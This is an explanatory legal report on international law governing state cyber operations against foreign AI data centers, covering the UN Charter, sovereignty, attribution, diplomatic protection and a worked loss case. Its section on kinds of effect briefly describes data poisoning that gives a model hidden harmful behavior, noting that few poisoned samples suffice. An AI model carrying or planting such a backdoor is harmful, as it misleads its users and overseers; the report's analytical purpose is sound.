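# International law on state cyber operations against foreign AI data centers

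## The law that applies and why AI data centers are now discussed as targets

No treaty specifically covers cyber operations against AI data centers, or governs in general what states may do to one another through computer networks. The cybercrime conventions commit governments to prosecuting offenders and helping one another with investigations, but they do not regulate governments' own operations. So when one state spies on, disrupts or destroys a civilian AI data center in another state, lawyers apply rules that states made for other purposes. These include the ban on force in the United Nations Charter of 1945, unwritten rules that protect a state's territory and its internal choices, and the law on what follows when a state breaks an obligation.

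Hardly any government now disputes that these rules apply to computer networks. Schmitt and Vihul, two of the most cited lawyers in the field, note that commentators often attribute the obscurity of legal norms on cyber activities to an "alleged" shortage of applicable law. The disagreements are about what the old rules require when the damage is digital. This matters for AI data centers because much of the value inside them consists of files.

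### What an AI data center is, and why a rival might want it to fail

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips, along with their power and cooling equipment, which companies use to train or run AI models. It differs from an ordinary data center mainly in density and power use. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Such a cluster draws about 150 megawatts (the article prints 150,000 megawatts, evidently an error), and the article predicts that single training runs will need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. A facility that runs finished models for users needs about half as much power as a training facility.

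Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. An intruder can copy, alter or erase them. An intruder can also tamper with the training data so that the resulting model is unreliable or has hidden harmful behavior, which engineers call data poisoning. Other operations attack the data center's electricity and cooling instead. All of these may begin with the same kind of break-in, but their effects are very different, and most of the legal rules depend more on the effects than on the method.

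The motive for sabotage is fear of what a rival could do with the finished system. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on that fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modeled partly on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. The three present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, arguing that sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the reasoning that great powers will fear for their security and survival if one of them alone develops artificial superintelligence, a system better than humans in every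 strategically important domain, and will therefore stop one another by force. This prediction about state behavior does not establish that using force in this way would be lawful.

Frelinger and Mueller, writing for the research organization RAND, start from the same danger but propose a different policy, which they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and build up its ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

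### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

The idea of sabotage came much closer to public policy debate in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama. The report's premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is about to. It recommends that American policymakers run an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI" and prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". The stolen technology would very possibly be model weights.

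The passages that caused controversy are in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes considers how a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that he thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes treats missiles and bombs as the final option and the one most likely to escalate. TechRadar presents sabotage as something the United States "should" do. Wilkins's reading, that a lagging state could do it, fits better with the executive summary, which recommends an exercise rather than an attack.

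Stokes later discussed the options at an online event in early September. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he urged the Defense Department and other agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before deciding that extreme measures were necessary. He conceded that physical strikes could draw the two countries into full-scale war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it reckless to attack data centers merely because China might use them for AGI.

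The CNAS summary itself gives reasons to doubt the urgency. It says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to convert the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. It also says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the fixed goal there that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that wanted to excuse sabotage as a response to grave and imminent danger would have to answer both points.

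In China, the press reacted fiercely. Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. 蕃新聞 reports that its former editor-in-chief, Hu Xijin, wrote on September 5 that China should treat a military attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. Hu added that such a threat was meant to deter an attack.

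Neither text is a statement by the Chinese government, so neither is strong evidence of China's legal views. Both also focus on bombing, which became a real danger to data centers when Iran struck Amazon's in 2026. They give little guidance on how Beijing would classify a covert cyber operation that ruined a training run, and the law is least settled on operations of that kind.

### Where the rules come from and how much each source weighs

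The most authoritative source is the Charter of the United Nations, a treaty that binds every member state and prevails over their other treaties where those conflict with it. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Neither article mentions computers, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has held that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses.

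Most of the relevant law below the threshold of force is customary international law, which is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). Custom binds states as fully as a treaty does, but someone has to prove that a customary rule exists. This is difficult for cyber operations because states conduct them in secret and deny them afterwards, without revealing whether they considered them lawful.

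Lawyers work out the consequences of a breach using the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as an accurate statement of customary law. NATO members accept that the customary law of state responsibility applies in full to cyber operations. Under the articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation it owes. The articles also list the circumstances that excuse a breach, such as necessity, and set out what the responsible state owes and how the injured state may respond. A legal adviser to a victim state establishes the facts, then works through these questions in much the same order.

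The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which advisers often consult first, is not legally binding. It is a 2017 restatement by nineteen experts of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia led the drafting, and Michael Schmitt directed the project. According to CCDCOE, the 2013 first edition covered only the gravest operations, those that amount to force or take place in war, and the second added everyday incidents that fall short of both. Most operations against a data center would probably fall into the second group. CCDCOE also states that the manual represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, it is scholarly writing, a subsidiary means of determining the law.

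A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. The University of Reading announced that CCDCOE would host the work and that Schmitt would again direct it. Schmitt said in the announcement that the text was being revised because states have begun to take their own positions on how the law governs cyber activities. The work was continuing in June 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), which reported a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes but did not name the edition. It is unclear how close Tallinn Manual 3.0 is to publication, and for now the 2017 text is the one to cite.

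The fastest-growing source is the national position, a state's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) says that the manual has made a great contribution, but that only states can settle the gray areas with authority, through their actions and public positions. A position does not bind other states, but it is evidence of *opinio juris*, and a government that has published one will find it awkward to argue the opposite when its own operation comes to light. Where the manual and a state's position differ, the position is the better guide to that state's view. For example, the manual treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, but the United Kingdom has publicly rejected that view, so citing the manual alone would not persuade its government.

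States have found it easiest to agree on voluntary norms, the weakest source in law. In 2015 UN members endorsed eleven such norms for state conduct in cyberspace, three of which concern critical infrastructure. The norms are not law, although a norm may repeat what a legal rule already requires. A UN working group discussed the norms and the law for five years, until July 2025. According to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, its final report reaffirmed existing rules and added nothing new, and after objections negotiators deleted a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) finds the same reluctance in the law of armed conflict, where governments affirm that the law applies but avoid elaborating it. It attributes this to states liking the flexibility of voluntary norms and wanting to avoid the constraints of legal rules. A permanent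 UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has taken over the working group's discussions.

### How many states have taken a position

More than 100 states have now published views on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to The National. That count includes states that have spoken only through a regional body. The African Union, with 55 members, adopted a common position in January 2024, and the European Union, with 27, adopted a declaration that November. Members of these two bodies make up most of the total. This makes the count less useful to an adviser than it looks, because texts that dozens of governments negotiate tend to stay general on the points where those governments differ.

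*International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations: A Common Baseline for NATO Allies*, by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, gives the clearest picture of one group of states, the NATO allies. It is forthcoming in issue 44 of the *NATO Legal Gazette*. Kasper heads the law branch at CCDCOE, and Veersalu is a former researcher there. The survey draws on the CyberLaw Toolkit, a public database of national positions. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, 27 of the 32 allies had a position on record in early 2026. Seventeen had published their own, and 10 were relying on the EU declaration alone. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing.

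Kasper and Veersalu found more agreement among NATO allies than their well-known disputes suggest. All the allies that have published positions accept that the UN Charter applies, and none asks for a new treaty. They judge whether an operation is a use of force by its effects, not its means. They disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right, and about whether states have a binding duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for harmful operations. Most say this duty exists, while Britain and the United States hold that it does not yet exist for cyberspace. Kasper and Veersalu caution that silence in a position does not signal agreement. A survey of NATO members also cannot establish customary law for the rest of the world, including China, which is one of the two parties in the conflict that CNAS imagines.

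### The ladder of rules

The substantive rules rank violations by seriousness. The National traces this ranking to the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court held that the United States had used force by arming and training the rebels, although no American army had invaded, but that merely funding them was unlawful intervention. It reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A more serious violation usually includes the less serious ones. A cyber operation that burned down a data center, for example, would breach sovereignty as well as the ban on force, so a victim that could not prove a use of force might still prove a breach of sovereignty.

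A state may respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as expelling diplomats. It may do so whether or not anyone has wronged it.

The least serious violation is a breach of sovereignty. On the majority view, a state can commit one by causing harmful effects on another's territory by cyber means, even without coercion or force. The injured state may then demand an end to the operation and reparation. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's earlier violation. ComplexDiscovery reports that most allies would probably find a breach where the harm is substantial and none where it is negligible, and would judge cases in between individually. On the British view, a breach of sovereignty is not a violation in itself, so the victim of an operation that breaks no other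 rule can respond only with retorsion. The National counts espionage and data theft as plain violations of sovereignty, a position many governments do not accept.

The next rule prohibits intervention, which means coercing another state in a matter it is entitled to decide freely. The example the allies cite most often is tampering with elections. A victim of intervention can respond in the same ways as to a breach of sovereignty, and has the advantage that Britain also accepts this rule.

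The third rung is a use of force, which Article 2(4) prohibits. The usual test for a cyber operation is whether its consequences are comparable to those of conventional force. The victim may take the matter to the UN Security Council and may take countermeasures, which must not involve force. On the majority view, it may not yet respond with military force.

Only an armed attack gives the victim state the right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to use force in self-defense, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. The response need not take the same form as the attack, so a state could lawfully answer a sufficiently destructive cyber operation with conventional military force. Most states hold that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks, but the United States treats any illegal use of force as one, as Richard Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department,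 confirmed in a lecture in April 2024.

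## Record what was done, where the data center stands and who owns it

Most of the rules depend on an operation's effects, so a legal adviser to the victim state cannot tell which rule the operation broke until someone has established what it did. The intruder's method of entry matters mostly as evidence of who the intruder was.

The first task is to record the operation's damage, duration, reversibility and harm to others. Damage covers whatever the operation copied, altered, erased or broke, with a cost for each item. Duration runs from the first effect to full recovery, and the first effect may come long before anyone notices it. Reversibility depends on whether the owner can restore the data center from backups or has to rebuild it. Harm to others means losses outside the site, which can make an operation more serious and give other states a reason to complain.

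The company running the data center holds most of the evidence, and its engineers can overwrite that evidence while trying to get the site running again. The adviser should immediately ask the company to keep copies of logs and damaged files. The host government can often require this. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists among the risks of building abroad that a host government may have legal power to make companies disclose data. After an attack, the victim state could use the same power to collect evidence.

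Even a physical attack can leave basic facts in dispute. On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were damaged in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that drones hit all three and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. But Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. An aimed strike and falling debris raise different legal questions, and a cyber operation usually leaves investigators less evidence than either.

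### Five kinds of effect

**Theft** copies something valuable, most likely model weights, and leaves the original in place, so the data center keeps working. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the consulting firm Gladstone AI described one such case in April 2025, in which an intruder had stolen intellectual property from the AI data center of a leading American technology company. Theft leaves no physical trace, only records of access and outgoing data, if the company kept them. Nobody can undo it, because the owner cannot make the thief delete every copy.

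**Corruption** damages a model without stopping it, through data poisoning or a direct change to the weights. It too leaves no physical trace. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. The poisoned samples can therefore be a tiny fraction of the training data, and the owner may notice only when the model malfunctions in use. To prove corruption, investigators need a clean copy for comparison and a date after which they no longer trust the files.

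An **outage** stops the site while leaving files and equipment intact. It ends when power, cooling or software is restored, and it need not leave a physical trace. But an outage can be hard to distinguish from physical damage. Gladstone also learned of an attack on a single component that would have shut down an AI data center for months had it succeeded. Perrigo reports that many critical parts come mostly or only from China and that some have waiting lists of several years. An interruption can therefore be very long even when the repair costs little, so the record should list the repair cost and the length of the interruption separately.

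**Erasure** deletes weights, training data or saved progress. The drives still work, so again an investigator may have nothing to photograph. The loss depends on backups. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and can resume from the latest one that survived. If the intruder deleted all the checkpoints too, the developers have to restart training from the beginning.

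**Destruction** breaks equipment, such as chips or the systems that cool them. It is the only one of the five that always leaves physical traces. The owner has to buy replacements, and experts from other countries can examine the wreckage, which makes the victim state's account easier to believe.

A single operation may have several of these effects. If an intruder copies the weights and then erases them, the adviser should record both acts, because the copying may be lawful or disputed while the erasure is plainly a breach.

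### The worked case and its figures

In this invented case, State A carries out a cyber operation against an AI data center in State B. A company incorporated in State C owns the building, the chips and the model weights. The operation passes through computers in State D. The four states are at peace when it begins.

The site has 100,000 chips, which cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in all. Each chip rents for $2 an hour, so a day of chip time across the site is worth 100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million. Each rule can be tested on all five variants of the case.

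| Variant | What happens | Loss | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | State A copies the weights | No chip time lost | None |
| Corruption | State A spoils a model, and the company finds out months later | Depends on retraining and on harm to users | None |
| Outage | The site stops for 10 days | 10 × $4.8 million = $48 million | None |
| Erasure | 60 days of training disappear, with no usable checkpoint | 60 × $4.8 million = $288 million | None |
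| Destruction | 20,000 chips are ruined and nobody is injured | 20,000 × $30,000 = $600 million | Ruined chips |

A rent of $2 an hour is low for late 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median November price for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance. Some providers charge less than $2 for the H100, but the median for the newer B200 is $7.99. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in the spring of 2026, as demand for AI services surged. Because prices can change this quickly, an adviser should value lost chip time at the prices on the days the company lost it.

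At $3.92 an hour, the outage would cost about $94 million and the erasure about $564 million. The erasure would cost nearly as much as the destruction, at $600 million, although it causes no physical damage. Any rule that depends on physical damage could therefore treat two losses of similar size very differently.

These sums are rough. The purchase price of $30,000 is a round assumption, which a real claimant would replace with the prices on its invoices. The rental price only approximates the loss to a company that trains its own models, because such a company does not collect rent on its chips and saves some electricity during an outage. The figure for destruction leaves out the time that the company waits for new chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a company with 20,000 idle chips loses $960,000 a day, or about $173 million over 180 days. Theft has no figure because the owner still has its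 weights and all its chip time. The owner loses exclusivity, which might be worth more than the building, but the parties would value it very differently.

The imaginary site is modest by current standards. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of AI data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In late November 2026, it estimated Project Rainier in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts. It estimated OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, and the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

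If the chips in the worked case are H100s, the site is about an eighth the size of New Carlisle and a tenth the size of Abilene. A 10-day outage at Abilene would cost about $489 million at the same $2 an hour per chip. The site in the worked case is still close to average size. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers have an average capacity of about 159 megawatts, and Modern War Institute gives roughly 150 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

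Real sites also grow so fast that a published figure can soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* put Abilene at half a million H100-equivalents earlier in 2026, about half the November figure. The record should therefore give the number of chips in operation on the day of the attack.

### Harm to people outside the site

The strikes of March 2026 are the best evidence of how far the damage from one data center can spread. They were physical attacks in wartime, but customers lose the same services when a cyber operation takes a site offline. AWS divides each cloud region into zones that are supposed to back one another up. Abuwasel reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, so the usual backups failed. Three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages. Nighat (2026) adds in *Data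 embassies* that airports froze and the stock market shut. Many affected companies had no significant business in the Middle East and did not know that their computing passed through it.

Abuwasel names no hospital among the victims, but a hospital with patient records in the same cloud region would have been exposed in the same way, and a death that followed would weigh far more in the legal assessment than lost revenue. The adviser should ask hospitals and emergency services early, while staff can still say which treatments they delayed and why.

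How far the harm spreads depends on what the data center was doing. If it only trains models, few outside users would notice a stoppage within hours. If it also answers users' queries or rents out ordinary cloud services, millions might. Brookings notes that companies have reason to run finished models near their users, where responses are faster, but can train models almost anywhere. The worked case does not specify any outside users. If a bank's payment system ran in the same building, the $48 million outage would be much more serious, even though the lost chip time would cost the same.

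Shutting down a data center can also cause harm through the electricity grid. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and a data center that suddenly stops drawing hundreds of megawatts can disturb the voltage for its neighbors or trip other equipment. The site in the worked case would be a minor load on a large national grid, though perhaps not on a weak local one. Some planned sites would draw far more power. At full capacity, the planned AI campus in the UAE could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

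For each of these losses, the record should trace the steps from the operation to the harm. State A is responsible for the consequences of its own acts, but it will dispute losses it blames on a bank's poor backups or a pre-existing grid fault.

### The host state and the owner's home state

State B has the most straightforward complaint. A state has authority over its territory and the equipment there, whoever owns it, so an operation that stops or wrecks machines in State B concerns State B's own rights. Whether a particular effect breaches State B's sovereignty or amounts to force is a separate question.

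The position of State C depends on what its company owns, and ownership in real projects is rarely as clear as in the worked case. The AWS data centers in the UAE are the simpler example, with the UAE as host and an American company as owner. Stargate UAE, the best-known AI project there, is less clearly American-owned, though it is often treated as American. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) announced that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the 1-gigawatt cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings and that the UAE's national security adviser controls the company.

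If a cyber operation burned down those buildings, the owner who bore the loss would be Emirati, but if it copied OpenAI's model weights from a server inside them, the injured company would be American. The adviser therefore needs to record separately who owns the land, the buildings, the chips, the weights and the customers' data. The adviser also needs to record the location of each site. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that after Iranian threats the UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, which may end up with different owners.

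A state exercises diplomatic protection when it takes up a claim against another state for one of its own companies or citizens. The International Law Commission adopted draft articles on the subject in 2006, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006). The articles give the home state a right to bring a claim but no duty to do so, so the company in the worked case cannot force State C to act.

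A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated. The one exception applies when foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business in the state where it was incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. The company then has the nationality of that other state. The shareholders' nationality alone is not enough for the exception to apply.

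The leading authority for the shareholder rule is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction* judgment (1970). The company was incorporated in Canada and supplied electricity in Spain through subsidiaries. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by Belgium's account held 88% of the capital. Belgium also pointed out that Canada had stopped protecting the company in 1952. Refworld's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* records that the court held, by fifteen votes to one, that Belgium had no standing to protect shareholders in a Canadian company. The court found that Spain's measures had affected the shareholders' interests, but that any rights infringed were the company's. It also feared competing claims from every state whose nationals held shares.

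This rule could change the result of the worked case if the company in State C owned the data center through a subsidiary incorporated in State B, as companies often do with foreign property. The subsidiary would be a national of State B, and running a large data center there would count as substantial business, so the exception would not apply. State C would be only the shareholder's home state. It could still claim for direct injury to the shareholder's own rights, such as the right to vote at meetings, but damage to the building does not injure those rights. An investment treaty might give the parent company a separate way to claim. The result might differ again in the theft variant, because a parent company often keeps ownership of its models even when a subsidiary owns the chips.

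Under the draft articles, the company must remain a national of State C from the date of the injury until State C formally presents the claim. If the company reincorporates abroad in between, State C could lose the right to bring the claim. The company must also normally seek a remedy in the courts of the state it accuses before State C can bring the claim. The articles waive that requirement if the company had no relevant connection with the accused state when the injury occurred. A company that State A attacked remotely would usually qualify for the waiver, but State A would probably dispute it if the company had offices and customers there.

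To exercise diplomatic protection, State C must still show that State A broke an obligation owed to State C. The claim for the breach of State B's territorial rights belongs to State B. The older rules on the treatment of foreigners developed mainly from cases in which a government mistreated foreigners on its own soil, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a company that one state attacks inside another.

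In a dispute from 1898, the attacker, the territory and the owner also belonged to three different states. During the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut telegraph cables that a British company operated under Spanish concessions, and Britain later sought compensation for the company. In 1923 a tribunal ruled for the United States because the cutting was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel concludes from this that companies are very unlikely to recover their losses from the 2026 strikes. The ruling does not settle the worked case, where no war is under way.

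### States whose data or services run there

A state may also be harmed by an operation against a data center it neither owns nor hosts. Its tax office may rent space in State B's data center, or its health service may depend on a model that runs there. If the state has only an ordinary cloud contract, the servers remain subject to State B's courts and police. It would have to argue that State A's operation interfered with the work of its government, and show which public services failed.

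Some governments have sought a stronger legal position through a data embassy, a set of servers in one country that an agreement places under the legal control of another. Unlike a backup in a foreign cloud, these servers have the same immunity as an embassy building under a treaty, according to Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). The host's officials may not enter or search them without consent.

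Two such arrangements were in operation in 2026, both in Luxembourg. Estonia signed the first agreement in 2017, a decade after cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, Estonia keeps its land, population and business registers and its state gazette in Luxembourg. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021.

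The Gulf states offer looser models. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud services in Bahrain, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025. The UAE has made bilateral data embassy agreements with France and Italy, Computer Weekly reports. The UAE and India have so far agreed only to explore the idea, according to New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026). Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that G42 is also offering to house other governments' data in its data centers. An adviser would need the text of each agreement to know whether it creates immunity or only promises cooperation.

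Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues that Estonia's example disproves the assumption that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively only on its own territory. The model leaves a gap in protection against third states, though, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Luxembourg's promise to keep its police away from Estonia's servers creates no duty for State A. The 1961 Vienna Convention, the general treaty on embassies, has far more parties, but EnterpriseAM notes uncertainty about whether it covers data centers.

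If State A erased Estonia's registers in Luxembourg, Luxembourg could complain about the effects on its territory. Estonia would have to rely on general international law and argue that State A had interfered with the functions of its government. It could use its agreement with Luxembourg as evidence, because the agreement identifies in advance which servers are used for government work.

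## Establish which state is responsible

Even with a record of the damage, State B has no claim until it can connect the operation to a state. Lawyers call this step attribution, but governments also use the word in other senses. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco et al., 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European scholars, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. In technical attribution, forensic investigators trace an operation's origin, methods and equipment. Political attribution is a government's public accusation, which often rests on intelligence. Legal attribution is the finding that the conduct counts as a particular state's own under the articles on state responsibility.

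Only legal attribution can justify countermeasures. A minister's announcement that State A was "behind" the erasure of 60 days of training does not settle whether State A is legally responsible. State A would be responsible if its own officers erased the training, and might be responsible if people it paid did so. If it merely ignored the attack, it would not be responsible for the erasure itself, but it might have breached a separate duty to stop the attackers.

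### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank or function, counts as the conduct of the state. State organs include military cyber commands and intelligence agencies. If a cyber unit of State A's armed forces attacked the data center, State B does not have to show that a minister ordered it.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its unit's acts even if the unit disobeyed orders. So if State A told its unit to copy the model weights and the unit also erased them, State A is responsible for both acts. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission. The officer's state is still responsible. But a state is not responsible for purely private conduct, such as an officer breaking into a network only to enrich himself.

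A state also cannot avoid responsibility just by leaving a group off its official list of agencies. A group that depends completely on the state and has no autonomy counts as a state organ in fact, though few hacker groups would meet that test.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private firm with a legal mandate to defend national networks. The state is responsible for what the firm does in that role, even if the firm exceeds its powers. A state-owned cloud company that rents out computers is doing ordinary business, so the state is responsible for its conduct only if the state gave it public powers or used its ownership to bring about the act in question.

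### Contractors and hacker groups

Article 8 applies to private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, so that State B needs to prove only one. Instructions are the simplest standard, met when State A asks a group to carry out a particular operation and the group does so. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state leads the group without specifying each act. Control is the most disputed standard, because the International Court of Justice set a strict test for it in the Nicaragua case.

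The United States had funded, armed and trained the rebels, known as the contras, and had helped to choose their targets and plan their operations. The court held that this support was not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A state that unlawfully arms a group is therefore not legally responsible for everything the group does.

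Effective control of a cyber operation means controlling it from start to finish, including having the power to make it fail. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a product, supervises the work and makes sure the product reaches the intended victims.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment. A state has "overall control" of an organized armed group if it supports the group and helps to coordinate or plan its activities. Some scholars favor this test for cyberspace, where a state can easily keep its involvement with hackers just short of effective control. But the International Court of Justice declined in 2007 to use it for state responsibility, and the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland support effective control in their national positions. Chen and colleagues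 conclude that it is premature to say the law has changed. They add that many hacker collectives are too loosely organized to meet the overall control test anyway.

Suppose State A hires a contractor to copy the model weights in State B. A contract or message that names the target is an instruction, so the theft is State A's act. The contractor also erases 60 days of training to cover its tracks. If State A only gave instructions, the erasure is its act only if it was incidental to the mission and did not clearly go beyond it. If State A had effective control of the operation while it was running, the erasure is its act even if the contractor ignored an order. The $288 million claim may therefore depend on evidence of supervision, such as messages in which an official approved each stage.

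State B's case is weaker if a hacker group chose the target on its own. Giving the group money, tools, encouragement and a safe place to live does not make its operation State A's act, though supplying the tools may itself be a wrongful act.

State A can also become responsible after the fact. Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. In the leading example, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of Iran. Praise alone is not adoption, so State B would have a weak case if State A's president only called the hackers patriots. But State A would struggle to deny adoption if its president announced that the outage would continue until State B lifted its trade restrictions.

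### How much evidence State B needs

The state making the claim normally has to produce the evidence. Chen and colleagues find no rule in current law that reverses this for cyber operations, though some writers would require the state whose computers were used to prove its innocence.

No single standard of proof applies. In 2007 the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence of genocide because the charge was grave. Outside court, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. Governments describe the minimum only loosely. Germany asks for a sufficient level of confidence, and Estonia for reasonable but not absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

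The Chinese and European teams that wrote the joint report disagree about whether the law requires a minimum level of evidence when a state acts on its own judgment of who is responsible. The Chinese team thinks it does, although the minimum may be impossible to define clearly. The European team thinks it does not, and that the legal risk comes from being wrong.

The NotPetya case is an example of good evidence. This destructive malware spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. In October 2020 the United States indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points to several independent clues in the indictment, including reused code and equipment that overlapped with an earlier operation. The public record does not show who authorized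 the spread beyond Ukraine. Under Article 4, Russia is responsible for its officers' official acts whoever approved them, so that gap matters little. No court has tested the indictment's allegations at trial.

The location of a server is much weaker evidence, because attackers can rent or hijack computers anywhere. A 2015 UN report by a group of government experts warned that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The Tallinn Manual gives a similar warning about operations that appear to come from a government's own computers.

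State B does not have to publish its evidence. Chen and colleagues found no national position that treats publication as a legal duty, although Russia says states should not accuse others publicly without supplying technical evidence. The 2015 UN report says accusations should be substantiated, and Germany notes that explaining an accusation makes it easier for other states to accept the response. State B could publish enough to persuade other governments while keeping its intelligence sources secret.

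Some of the best evidence may come from breaking into foreign computers. The Chinese team argues that a state should not base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, and that a response based on such evidence should not count as lawful. The European team argues that State B would be responsible for the break-in, but that its response could still be lawful if the attribution was correct. The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 supports the European view, at least in court. The court condemned the British navy's sweep of mines from Albanian waters without consent, but relied on the evidence it uncovered.

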